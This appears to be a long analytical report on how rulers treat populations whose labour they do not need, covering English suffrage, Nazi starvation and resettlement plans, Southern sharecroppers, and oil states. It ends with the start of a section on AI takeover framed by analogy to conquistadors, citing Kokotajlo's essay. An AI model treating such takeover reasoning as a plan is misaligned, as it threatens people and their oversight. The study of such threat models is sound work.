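The rich could offer to share, but the poor have reason not to believe them. Suppose the poor can organise a revolt in only one year out of four, perhaps after a bad harvest. In the other three years the rich have no reason to pay. Even if the rich handed over everything in the dangerous year, the poor would average (100 + 3 × 40)/4, or 55 a year. That is less than the 70 a year they would get by revolting, so people who care as much about later years as about this one would revolt anyway. Once the poor can vote, they can tax the rich in quiet years too. If that brings them 71 every year, they have no reason to revolt, and the rich keep 29 instead of nothing.

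The argument works only if the threat of revolt is occasional. If the poor could revolt every year, the rich could buy them off every year and keep power to themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany's strong socialist movement won social insurance before full democracy. The condition for revolt does not depend on whether the rich need the poor as workers, so a population without economic value to its rulers could still get concessions if it could credibly threaten them.

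Some good evidence supports the theory. Riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), found that districts close to the farm labourers' riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect MPs who favoured reform.

Spending on poor relief in England and Wales fell from about £7 million in 1832 to £4 million in 1837, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Its defenders can answer that the act of 1832 mostly enfranchised the middle class, but then the act did not appease the people most likely to revolt. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), explain reform without a threat of revolution. They argue that when there were few voters, politicians won elections by handing out favours, and much of the elite preferred a larger electorate that would reward spending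 on things like clean water. In 1867 the Conservatives and Liberals were also competing to take credit for reform.

The largest movement for the vote was Chartism, which collected millions of signatures between 1838 and 1848. In April 1848, while revolutions were breaking out across Europe, its supporters gathered in London to present another petition. The government swore in tens of thousands of special constables. Parliament rejected the demands, and most working men waited at least another nineteen years for the vote.

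## Rural people judged surplus in Germany's plans and in the American South, 1930 to 1970

Between the world wars, economists in Europe and the United States thought that too many people lived from farming. They tried to calculate the size of this surplus, whereas Malthus had made only a general argument about food and population. German planners used the idea in schemes to starve or remove tens of millions of people in Eastern Europe. In the American South, most of the farm workers experts considered unnecessary eventually left for the cities.

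### How economists counted surplus farmers

Rexford Tugwell, an adviser to President Roosevelt, said in 1933 that the United States could probably raise all the farm products it needed with half its farmers. Black (1939), in *The Problem of Surplus Agricultural Population*, quotes him and finds that people who talked about a surplus meant different things. Some meant the two million young Americans stuck on farms because the Depression had closed off jobs in the cities. Others meant that farmers lived worse than comparable people elsewhere, or that a smaller population would produce more per head. Whether farmers counted as surplus by their living standards depended on the place used for comparison, since farmers in Alabama might live as well as workers in Alabama's own cities but worse than workers in the rest of the country.

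Moore, in *Agricultural Population and Rural Economy in Eastern and Southern Europe*, published an estimate for Europe in 1944. Let y be the value of what a region's farms produce per head of its farming population, and Y the European average. The surplus share of the farming population is then

1 − y/Y

Farms in Eastern Europe produced about 55% of the average per head, so 45% of the farming population was judged surplus. In Albania the surplus was over 77%, while Latvia had about 10% too few people in farming. If Eastern Europe's land had been as productive as France's, the surplus would still have been 35%.

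The result depends mostly on the choice of Y, the standard. If the standard were 50% higher, the surplus in Eastern Europe would be 63%, and if it were half as high, the region would have 10% too few farmers. The formula also assumes that the harvest would stay the same if nearly half the farmers left. Moore admitted that his standard was somewhat arbitrary and noted that no living person can be surplus in an absolute sense. He thought these people needed other work. He did not expect war deaths to make the survivors better off, because war also destroys orchards, vineyards and other farm capital.

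Many young German economists had come to similar conclusions about Eastern Europe in the 1930s. According to The Independent's *Architects of Annihilation by Götz Aly & Susanne Heim*, they blamed its poverty on overpopulation, small farms and labour-intensive crafts. After 1939 some of them worked for the German government, which had the power to move or kill the people they had counted.

### The Hunger Plan and Generalplan Ost

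The British blockade made it hard for Germany to import grain during the war. On Hitler's instructions, Herbert Backe, the state secretary in the food ministry, worked out how to feed the army from the Soviet Union. Senior officials discussed this on 2 May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion. They planned to seize the "surplus" food of the fertile regions, meaning the food that normally went to Soviet cities and the less fertile regions. The plan thus treated the people who ate that food as surplus too. The officials expected "umpteen" million people to starve and later put the number at 30 million, according to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*.

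*The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* describes historians' disagreement about how much this plan shaped the army's orders. The historian Adam Tooze says in an interview, *The Nazi killing mentality*, that the plan never became fully operational because Germany had too few troops behind the front to starve whole cities. People could leave for the countryside or trade for food, and some soldiers shared their rations. Prisoners of war could not leave or trade, and about three million of them died. The cost of removal, k in the earlier sum, was very low for people who were already behind barbed wire. German and Finnish forces also surrounded Leningrad, where perhaps a million civilians died, most of them from hunger.

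Generalplan Ost, or General Plan East, was a plan to settle Germans in Eastern Europe after a German victory and to expel or enslave most of the people living there. According to Military Wiki, the planners meant to remove 80–85% of Poles, 75% of Belarusians, 65% of Ukrainians and half of Czechs. The plan's main author was Konrad Meyer, an agricultural scientist at Berlin University who worked for Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. In January 1942, Meyer lectured on the planning of the annexed eastern territories to members of a leading German scientific society (Heinemann 2003, *Wissenschaft, Planung, Umvolkung*).

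The table compares the plans with what happened. The Hunger Plan total comes from Timothy Snyder's *Bloodlands* (2010), and the figure of 31 million for Generalplan Ost comes from Globe at War's *The Wannsee Conference and Generalplan Ost* (2012). Versions of Generalplan Ost differed, so this figure is only a rough guide.

| Plan | People it was meant to affect | What happened by 1945 |
|---|---|---|
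| Hunger Plan | about 30 million, by starvation | about 4.2 million Soviet citizens starved |
| Generalplan Ost | at least 31 million, by removal | the SS expelled about 110,000 Poles around Zamość, its main trial |
| Murder of the Jews | over 11 million, on a list from January 1942 | Germans and their helpers killed 5 to 6 million |

Germany carried out about 14% of the Hunger Plan and hardly any of Generalplan Ost, but it killed about half of the Jews on its list. The list included Jews in Britain and other countries that Germany never controlled, so it killed a much higher share of those within its reach. The plan to murder the Jews also had the weakest economic case of the three.

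### Did population economics cause the Holocaust?

Götz Aly and Susanne Heim argue in *Architects of Annihilation*, first published in German in 1991, that economic planning was the main driving force. They built their case largely on Poland, where planners wanted bigger, more efficient farms that would put many peasants out of work. Some of these peasants could move into trade and crafts, but Jews owned many of the small businesses in those fields. The planners reasoned that if the Germans removed the Jews, Poles could take their place. In *The Holocaust and Population Policy*, Heim and Aly find proposals linking rural overpopulation to the removal of Jews in the papers of several experts from 1938 to 1941. On their account, the Germans judged several groups surplus and started with Jews because they were the easiest to remove.

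In *Architects of Annihilation*, a review of the English translation of Aly and Heim's book, Noakes credits them with proving that many experts drew up plans that involved getting rid of millions of people. But he finds little evidence that Hitler and Himmler decided on genocide because of those plans. Aly barely mentioned the experts in his next book on the subject, where he traced the crisis in Poland to the resettlement of hundreds of thousands of ethnic Germans. The SS deported Poles and Jews to make room for them, and so created the "overpopulation" itself, for ethnic reasons.

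The historian Dan Diner objected that Aly and Heim took the planners' documents at face value. An official who hated Jews could still write a memorandum about productivity. *Population, Economics and Genocide* (Housden, 1995) reports that Diner also pointed out that the Nazis had built race into their economics, so biology helped determine who counted as unproductive. This objection seems right, but the memoranda still mattered because they gave educated officials a respectable reason to take part.

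The economic thesis is weakest at explaining events outside Poland. In July 1944, when Germany was losing the war and short of transport, it deported about 1,700 Jews from the Greek island of Rhodes to Auschwitz, a deportation that no theory of Polish farming explains. Noakes reports that when the German commissioner for the Baltic states asked in 1941 whether to kill Jews regardless of their economic usefulness, Berlin answered that economic considerations were "fundamentally irrelevant".

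Erhard Wetzel, who worked on racial policy in the ministry for the occupied East, distinguished between Jews and Poles in his April 1942 comments on Generalplan Ost. He wrote that Germany obviously could not solve the Polish question by liquidating the Poles like the Jews, because this would burden the German people far into the future and frighten neighbouring peoples. By the planners' own calculations, Poles were a much larger surplus than Jews because there were far more of them.

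### What the labour shortage changed

If the Germans had killed people mainly because they didn't need their victims' labor, a labor shortage should have protected everyone who could work. The shortage began after the army failed to take Moscow in December 1941 and had to keep millions of men at the front. By February 1942 about two million Soviet prisoners had died. The government then began to send more of the survivors to farms, mines and factories in Germany, where many also died. By August 1944 more than seven million foreigners were working in Germany, most against their will.

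Hans Frank ruled the General Government, the part of occupied Poland that Germany had not annexed. In March 1941 he announced that four or five million Germans would replace its 12 million Poles within 15 to 20 years. Housden uses Frank's official diary to follow what he did next. In December 1942 food ran so short that two million Poles faced the loss of their rations. German offices discussed feeding only those who worked for Germany. Frank instead kept back 200,000 tonnes of grain that Berlin expected him to send, and decided to raise Polish workers' rations to 80% of the German level from September 1943. He wanted a quiet workforce, but he still said the Poles would have to go once Germany had won.

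The labour shortage made much less difference for Jews. On 3 and 4 November 1943, after uprisings in several camps and ghettos, SS men and police shot about 42,000 Jews in camps in the Lublin district. Most of them were workers, and many had been making goods for the German army. The Germans did keep some Jews alive to work. The ghetto in Łódź lasted until August 1944 because of its workshops, and that year the SS picked out tens of thousands of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz to work and killed most of the others. The need for labour delayed the deaths of some Jews, and a minority survived the war, but the policy of killing Jews did not change.

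The historian Ulrich Herbert argues in *Labour and extermination* (1993) that ideology came before economic interest. The evidence strongly supports him in the case of the Jews. Aly and Heim seem to have the better case on Soviet prisoners and Poles, because German officials treated these groups less murderously once they became useful. In the earlier sum, p had risen for all three groups, but the Germans gave it much less weight for Jews. General von Trotha had similarly driven the Herero into the desert although the colony needed them as workers.

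### Cotton planters who wanted more workers

Experts in Washington thought the South had too many farmers, but planters in Mississippi worried about having too few workers. Most of their workers were Black sharecroppers, families who farmed a plot with the landlord's mules and tools for a share of the crop, often half. To keep these families in place, planters used laws that made it illegal to hire another planter's workers or to be without work and a home. Many planters also offered their own workers protection from white violence.

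Planters were slow to buy tractors, which cut the labour needed to plant and cultivate cotton by about 30% but could not pick it. A planter needed whole families for the harvest, so he kept them all year and, since they were already there in spring, had them plough with mules.

A mechanical picker would remove that bottleneck. The inventor John Rust showed one at Stoneville, Mississippi, in 1936, and a newspaper in Jackson, the state capital, said it should be sunk in the Mississippi River, according to Cotton Grower's *Out of Necessity Comes Invention*. At a demonstration on a plantation near Clarksdale in 1944, picking a bale cost $5.26 by machine and $39.41 by hand, according to Nicholas Lemann's *The Promised Land* (1991). Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* says that machines cut the work on an acre of cotton from 125 hours to 25 and that each two-row picker replaced about 80 people.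 Farmers picked almost no cotton by machine in 1948 and 96% of it by the late 1960s.

But the number of sharecroppers had begun to fall long before that. The table gives rounded counts from the federal farm census.

| Year | Sharecroppers in the South | Decline since 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 776,000 | – |
| 1940 | 541,000 | 30% |
| 1950 | 347,000 | 55% |
| 1959 | 121,000 | 84% |

More than half of the sharecroppers had gone by 1950, when mechanical pickers were only starting to spread. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton. Many kept most of the money, evicted tenants and hired day labourers for the harvest. Tractors became more useful once planters no longer had to support families all year. Other sharecroppers left because they had found something better.

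### What a flood showed about cause and effect

In most parts of the South, Black workers left at the same time as planters bought machines, so it's hard to tell whether the machines pushed workers out or planters bought them because workers had left. In 1927 the Mississippi River broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Workers suddenly left some counties for a reason that had nothing to do with new machines, which gave two economists a way to separate the two explanations.

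The Red Cross set up refugee camps, which held 45% of the Black population from the flooded parts of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. Local planters largely controlled the camps. Guards forced Black men to work on the levees and beat people who tried to leave. Planters could apply to have their labourers sent back. Many families went north instead, and the planter LeRoy Percy called the loss of labour planters' most serious problem.

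Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) explain the departures with a simple model in *When the Levee Breaks*. A planter can pay less than a northern employer because a worker who leaves must pay for the move and gives up the planter's protection. Suppose the northern wage is worth 100 a year, protection is worth 10 and moving costs 20 a year. The planter then needs to pay only 70. If abuse in the camps reduces the value of protection to 4, and a family that has already lost its home can move for 10, he must pay 86. A machine that was too expensive when labour cost 70 may now be worth buying.

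To test this, they compared changes in 163 cotton counties, some flooded and some not, between 1900 and 1970. Between 1920 and 1930 the Black share of the population fell 14% further in flooded counties than in similar counties in the same state, so a county that would otherwise have been 50% Black was about 43% Black. The difference lasted until 1970. By 1940 farmers in the flooded counties had substantially more machinery than those elsewhere. The gap in tractors grew slowly. Flooded counties had only about 4 more for every 100 farms in 1940, but 62 more in 1970.

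The gap in machinery between the flooded counties and the others grew. If farmers had only been replacing equipment that the flood destroyed, the flooded counties should have moved ahead at once and the others should have caught up as their own equipment wore out. Hornbeck and Naidu also checked whether counties near big rivers would have mechanised sooner anyway, and found no similar change along other southern rivers that had not flooded. Their result is most convincing for the 1930s, since many other things could have affected these counties by 1970.

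Land prices did not jump after the flood, so landowners apparently did not expect to gain from the change. This fits their efforts to stop people from leaving. They could farm with machines but preferred not to while cheap workers were available.

Economists disagree about why workers left after 1948, when a mechanical picker could harvest the whole crop. Some think the picker displaced them, and others think rising wages elsewhere drew them away and made planters buy the picker. The economic historian Craig Heinicke attributes at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s to the picker alone. By 1970 most of the South's rural workers had left (Heinicke 2008).

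### Where the migrants went

Northern factories had begun to recruit Black southerners during the First World War, when immigration from Europe nearly stopped. In 1924 Congress restricted it permanently. The Second World War and the boom after it created many more jobs, and more than four million Black southerners left the South between 1940 and 1970. Factory work in Detroit or Chicago paid far better than sharecropping, although employers often gave Black workers the worst jobs, and landlords and banks confined them to crowded districts.

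Industrial jobs began to leave the northern cities while people were still arriving. Detroit lost 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963, according to Thomas Sugrue's *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* (1996). From the mid-1950s, Black unemployment was about twice the white rate. Some of the people whom southern farms no longer needed, or their children, found that northern industry did not need them either. Many found work in government or services, and others lived on unemployment benefits and welfare.

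People who stayed in the Mississippi Delta, the cotton region in the northwest of the state, were more vulnerable. In 1962, officials in Leflore County stopped handing out free federal food after Black residents tried to register to vote. About 22,000 people, most of them Black, had depended on this food in winter. A generation earlier, Delta planters had tried to bring such people back from the refugee camps, but by 1962 many white leaders were content to see them leave. The county resumed the programme in 1963 under pressure from Washington.

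Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie, in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999), argue that southern congressmen had long kept federal welfare away from farm workers because it would make the workers less dependent on planters. This opposition weakened once planters had machines. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 then raised the share of Black adults in Mississippi registered to vote from about 7% to 60% in two years. Food stamps and other federal programmes grew in the same period. Federal aid therefore reached southern farm workers partly because planters no longer needed them, and partly because they had gained allies and votes.

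### Why the outcomes were so different

Moore estimated that 45% of Eastern Europe's farming population was surplus, and Tugwell estimated that half of America's farmers were. Since these shares were about the same, the size of the surplus can't explain why the German government planned mass starvation while the American government paid landowners to plant less cotton. American officials often ignored what happened to evicted sharecroppers, but they had no plan to destroy them.

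Racism alone doesn't explain the difference either, because white southerners had built a legal system on it. They mostly wanted Black people as cheap and obedient workers. Nazi leaders saw Jews as a deadly enemy and wanted none left in Europe, so Jews' usefulness as workers could delay their killing but rarely prevent it. Poles fell in between, since the Nazis despised them but were willing to use their labor.

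The war gave Germany control over millions of people who had no rights under its rule, and made food so scarce that officials treated every person they had to feed as a burden. In America, the war created jobs for people leaving the cotton fields. They could also leave by train without a visa, though a planter or sheriff might try to stop them. Germany banned Jewish emigration in October 1941, after other countries had turned many refugees away.

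Having somewhere to go probably protected more Black southerners than the vote did, at least at first, since millions had left before 1965. The vote mattered more for people who stayed after farms mechanized and for migrants who lost their factory jobs.

Eastern Europe's farmers also turned out to be employable. About 60% of Poland's people made their living from farming in 1931 and about 30% in 1970. War deaths and new borders make the two figures hard to compare, but much of the change came from peasants and their children who took jobs in new factories.

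## Oil states, whose rulers need few workers, 1950 to 2026

Poland's peasants moved into factories that needed them, but governments that live on oil need their people's work much less. These states are the nearest modern test of how rulers treat a population they can do without, and writers on AI have coined the term "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse" associated with them. The outcomes for citizens vary widely. Oil helps pay for Norway's welfare state. Kuwait and Qatar support their citizens and leave most of the work to migrants, while most people in Equatorial Guinea saw little of an enormous rise in national income.

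### How oil income reached so few hands

A producing oil well needs very few workers, unlike a cotton plantation, which needed whole families for the harvest. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, employs only about 75,000 people in a country of 35 million. Finding oil and drilling wells takes a lot of capital and skill, and until the 1970s a few Western companies had most of both.

These companies bought their rights from rulers. In 1901 the shah of Persia let William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor, look for oil in most of the country for 60 years, in return for £20,000 in cash, the same amount in shares and 16% of the profits. In 1934 the ruler of Kuwait signed a 75-year concession for his whole territory. In Texas an oil company had to pay whoever owned the land, often a farmer, but in most other places the state owned the oil underground. In Kuwait the state was hardly distinct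 from the ruling family.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) describes how seven firms controlled the world's oil trade until governments nationalised the industry, mostly between 1973 and 1976. It cites an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Prices also rose. If a barrel cost 20 cents to produce and sold for $2 in the early 1960s and $11 in 1974, which is roughly right for the Gulf, the government's income from it would have risen from 90 cents to about $10.60, nearly twelve times as much before adjusting for inflation.

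### What a rentier state is

Economists define rent as income above the cost of production, and nearly all the price of a barrel of Gulf oil in 1974 was rent. The economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, described a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in 1987, requiring that the rents go directly to the state and that "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent" (quoted in Ross 2013, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*). Norway is not a rentier state by that standard, since most Norwegians work in other industries and pay high taxes.

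Mahdavy thought a government with such an income could ignore its citizens because it did not have to tax them. Later writers turned the American revolutionaries' slogan around and called this "no representation without taxation". Some direct evidence supports the idea. A review by Ross (2015) describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which people monitored officials more closely after a treatment that involved taxes but not after one that involved a windfall. In surveys from 15 African countries, people who saw less tax enforcement as resource income grew also asked less for democratic government. In 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015, income from oil and similarly concentrated resources was associated with weaker tax systems, according to *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, by Masi, Savoia and Sen.

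Rulers also use oil money to buy support. Kuwait's rulers used to depend on pearl merchants for revenue, and in 1938 leading merchants forced the ruler to accept an elected council, which he dissolved within the year. Jill Crystal, in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), argues that once oil revenue arrived, the merchants gave up their claim to a share in government in exchange for a share of the money. Ordinary Kuwaitis got schools, hospitals and government jobs.

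The same income can pay soldiers and police, so their wages do not depend on taxpayers. Other economists think rents also make rulers willing to spend more to stay in power, because an office is worth more when it comes with an oil field.

The claim that such rulers have less reason to educate people has weaker support. A government that does not need skilled workers loses little by neglecting schools. Thorvaldur Gylfason found in 2001 that school enrolment was lower in countries where natural resources made up a larger share of national wealth. But Jean-Philippe Stijns found in 2006 that countries with more resource income per person tended to have more schooling. Indonesia's military government used oil money to build more than 61,000 primary schools between 1973 and 1979. The rulers of Kuwait and Qatar have also paid for their citizens' education through university, whether or not they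 needed the graduates as workers.

### Few supporters or many

*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) offers a way to think about which rulers share wealth. A ruler has to keep some group of supporters loyal, and he does so in whatever way costs him least. Suppose each supporter wants a benefit worth $1,000 a year. The ruler can give supporters jobs and contracts worth that much, or spend $300 million on clinics and schools worth $1,000 a year to each person, supporter or not.

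If a ruler can win support either with favours worth $1,000 per supporter or with clinics costing $300 million in total, his choice depends on how many supporters he needs. For 10,000 supporters, favours cost $10 million, and he has no reason to build clinics. For a million, favours cost $1 billion, and clinics are cheaper. The two cost the same at 300,000 supporters. Oil can reduce the number he needs, because he can do without taxpayers. Supporters also get more if they can credibly threaten to back someone else.

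Wiens concludes that limits on a ruler have to be in place before the oil income arrives. Afterwards the ruler has little reason to accept any, so advising him to set up an independent watchdog over his own revenue is rather futile.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

In 2001 Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those with larger fuel exports relative to their economies were less democratic. This measure made poor countries look more dependent on oil, partly because they used less of it at home. Nigeria looked more dependent than the United States, even though it produced less oil per person. Later studies mostly use the value of oil produced per person, and the pattern remains. Ross found in 2015 that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. In a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies,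 oil also had a negative effect on democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo doubted that oil causes authoritarianism. Oil countries might also differ from others in their history or religion, or in something nobody had measured. To avoid this problem, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) compared countries with their own past, using data going back as far as 1800. If oil harms democracy, Venezuela, for example, should have become less democratic as it came to rely on oil. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight fitted this prediction. Democracy and resource income rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical tests also found no general harm to democracy.

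Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data and raised two objections. An effect could not have appeared in most of the two centuries, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Also, a country's own past is a poor comparison when the whole world is changing. If oil states move from 30 to 40 on a 100-point democracy scale while other countries move from 40 to 70, oil states have improved but have gained 20 points less than the others.

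From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500. Andersen and Ross think nationalisation explains the timing, because rulers did not get most of the oil money until then, but they admit they lack the data to prove it.

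The effect is not very large in their own estimates. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. Moving the date by four years therefore makes a big difference to the estimate. They reply that their figures understate how much oil helps dictators, because the figures also include democracies, which oil does not seem to harm on average.

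The evidence suggests that dictators pump less oil than other rulers, so reverse causation probably doesn't explain the link between oil and dictatorship. Companies avoid badly governed countries, and rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as poorer ones.

Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the political curse, in which oil helps autocrats stay in power, is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and so did Indonesia. The small Gulf monarchies might not exist as separate states without oil and the British protection that came with it, whereas other small principalities were absorbed by larger neighbours. Counting only the survivors therefore overstates how well oil preserves monarchs. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they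 no longer find a curse.

Researchers still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists, but Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian governments. Oil is much less able to turn a working democracy into a dictatorship.

ExxonMobil found oil in Guyana in 2015, and oil now provides over 37% of government revenue and 92% of exports. In 2020 the governing party lost an election and refused to leave office for five months. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) argues that the cause was winner-take-all elections in a country divided between people of Indian and African descent, rather than oil. Parties there had fought over election results long before 2015. This explanation seems right for 2020, when oil money had barely begun to arrive. But if oil money changes politics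 by slowly freeing a government from its taxpayers, it is too early to say what it will do to Guyana.

### Four countries with oil

The table gives rounded figures for four producers. Output per person is the World Bank's estimate for 2024, and it counts migrants as well as citizens.

| Country | Large-scale production began | Government at the time | Population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
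| Norway | 1971 | elected parliament | 5.6 million | $87,000 |
| Kuwait | 1946 | ruling family under British protection | 5 million | $32,000 |
| Qatar | 1949 | ruling family under British protection | 3.1 million | $76,000 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1990s | president who took power in a coup | 1.9 million | $7,000 |

When a company found the Ekofisk oil field in 1969, Norway had been governed by parliament since 1884 and had an honest civil service and strong unions. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts its oil income into a fund that held about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or about $350,000 per inhabitant. Governments are supposed to spend only about 3% of the fund each year. Ordinary taxes still pay for most public spending, so Norway's politicians need people to work as well as to vote for them. Norway is therefore a poor test of what happens to people whose work nobody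 needs.

About a third of Kuwait's five million inhabitants are citizens. They pay no income tax and get free health care and schooling, and most of those with jobs work for the government, often in overstaffed offices. Qatar is even more generous to its citizens, who make up perhaps one in nine of its inhabitants.

Migrants, mostly from South Asia, the Philippines, Egypt and other poorer countries, do nearly all the private-sector work. Under the kafala sponsorship system, a worker's right to stay depends on an employer. In 2020 Qatar loosened the system by letting workers change jobs without their employer's permission, and set a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month plus food and housing. But migrants who lose their jobs generally have to leave. Their home countries paid for their upbringing and will have to support them in old age.

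So in Kuwait and Qatar, the people whose labour the economy could do without live far better than those whose labour it needs. This contradicts the simple claim that people fare badly once those in power have no use for their work. It also shows that being needed does little for workers whom an employer can easily replace.

In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, most people remained poor as oil made the country richer. Its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, killed many of its educated people and drove perhaps a third of the population abroad. His nephew Teodoro Obiang overthrew him in 1979 and was in power when Mobil found a large offshore field in 1995. Output per person rose from a few hundred dollars in the early 1990s to nearly $20,000 in 2008, yet a household survey in 2006 found 77% of people in poverty.

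Human Rights Watch found in *Manna From Heaven?* (2017) that Equatorial Guinea's government spent 2–3% of its budget on health and education in 2008 and 2011, and about 80% on large building projects. A French court convicted President Obiang's son, the vice-president, of embezzlement in 2017. Oil production has since fallen greatly, and life expectancy is still about 64 years, nearly twenty years less than in Norway.

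### What decides between provision and neglect

Prior institutions explain part of this. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2018) conclude that the harm resource income does to taxation depends on the political institutions a country adopted before it became resource-rich. *Margin Play* cites a 2023 study of 3,800 African districts in which stronger institutions similarly increased the economic gains from resource income. Norway and Equatorial Guinea fit this pattern well, but Kuwait and Qatar do not, because their rulers faced few formal limits and still built hospitals. Institutions seem to explain people's political influence better than their access to health care.

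What an oil state can give each citizen also depends heavily on how many citizens it has. Qatar budgeted about $42 billion of oil and gas revenue for 2025, which is roughly $120,000 for each of its 350,000 or so citizens, but under $14,000 for each of its 3.1 million inhabitants. Nigeria produces about 1.5 million barrels a day, worth some $38 billion a year at $70 a barrel. That is less than $170 before costs for each of its 230 million people, so even an honest government could not offer them what Kuwaitis get. A small population does not ensure that people benefit, however. Equatorial Guinea's oil was worth around $10,000 a year per inhabitant in 2008, and most inhabitants stayed poor.

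How a ruler treats his citizens also depends on whom he fears. Kuwait's ruling family had faced a revolt by its merchants, and in the 1950s and 1960s Arab nationalists were overthrowing kings across the region. Iraq claimed Kuwait in 1961 and invaded it in 1990. A ruler facing such threats has good reason to want citizens to prefer him to the alternatives. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic food for more than a year, and the Saudi king announced some $130 billion in new spending. Obiang had more to fear from relatives, officers and foreign mercenaries, who tried to overthrow him in 2004. He could deal with such people through favours and a loyal guard, and building clinics in distant villages would not have made him safer from them.

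Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about the vote suggests that rulers will stop keeping promises made under threat once the danger passes. Gulf rulers have kept theirs for some seventy years without giving citizens control of the government. Perhaps the danger never fully passed, or perhaps the rulers could easily afford to keep their promises. But citizens cannot enforce them. Kuwait's emir suspended its elected parliament in 2024, and Qatar abolished elections to its advisory council the same year, after holding them once.

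Such arrangements also depend on the price of oil. *Pathways to instability* (Vlaskamp, 2025) compared 29 oil-rich countries during the 1980s, when the price fell from almost $37 a barrel to under $20. Every country that became unstable relied heavily on oil income but had little of it per person, and also had extensive patronage, relatively generous public services or considerable political freedom. Countries with more oil per person could usually keep up their spending.

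Finally, citizens as well as rulers have a reason to limit who counts as a citizen, because each new citizen reduces what the others can get. Kuwait's nationality law of 1959 favoured families settled there before 1920, and about 100,000 people, known as Bidoon, still have no recognised nationality. About 400,000 Palestinians lived in Kuwait in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and officials. After Palestinian leaders sided with Iraq, the government forced out most of those who had stayed through the Iraqi occupation and hired other foreigners in their place. Since 2024 it has also taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had received it through marriage.

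### When the land is wanted and the people are not

Most oil lies under desert or sea, where rulers can collect oil revenue without moving many people. The Niger Delta is an exception, because wells and pipelines there ran through the farms and fishing waters of the Ogoni, who got few of the jobs and suffered much of the pollution. After the Ogoni organised mass protests, Nigeria's military government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other Ogoni men in 1995.

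The landless people whom Tania Li described in rural Asia are in much the same position, and they can die slowly of hunger and untreated illness without anyone ordering their deaths. Li uses Michel Foucault's distinction between governments that "make live" and those that "let die", and asks why some choose to keep people alive.

Li answers by comparing India with Indonesia. In 2001 people in India were going hungry during a drought while government stores held tens of millions of tonnes of grain. Activists went to the Supreme Court, which ordered the states to serve cooked meals in primary schools and carry out other food programmes. In 2005 parliament promised rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year. Li credits left-wing parties, campaigners, judges and sympathetic officials, who could push for these measures because India had elections and a fairly free press. India now gives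 free grain to about 800 million people, although many of them still lose land to mines and dams.

In Indonesia the army and its allies killed perhaps half a million people in 1965 and 1966 and destroyed the organised left. Li argues that the rural poor therefore had hardly anyone to defend them when companies took their land. Her contrast does not explain everything, because the government responsible for the massacres used oil money to build those 61,000 schools and to subsidise fertiliser and rice. Hunger had helped the communists recruit in the villages, and the generals did not want that to happen again.

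## Conquest as a model for AI taking power, 2010 to 2026

Some writers on AI use the history of conquest to describe a case in which the technology itself is the early holder. In all the earlier cases in this report, including that of the generals in Jakarta, the early holders were people.

The comparison with conquest was first made about aliens. In April 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned against trying to contact them. He said a visit from them would be much like Columbus's landing in America, "which didn't turn out well for the Native Americans", according to Heussner's *Stephen Hawking* (2010), a report for ABC News. He repeated the comparison in a 2016 documentary quoted in National Geographic's *Stephen Hawking* (2018). In a 2014 newspaper article, he and three other scientists had likened the approach of advanced AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing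 that it would arrive in a few decades.

Hawking did not explain how a few shiploads of people could defeat an empire. Daniel Kokotajlo tried to, because he thought the explanation mattered for AI.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2020) wrote *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* while working at AI Impacts, a research group. The essay offers three conquerors as counterexamples to a view held by many people he respected, that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. He later called one version of this view the China Argument: China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would need almost godlike powers to do it. The essay draws five lessons from the conquerors' stories.

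Cortés landed with only about 500 men and Pizarro with 168, while Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Europeans. An AI that started in one laboratory, with little money and no soldiers, would also have a tiny share of the world's resources.

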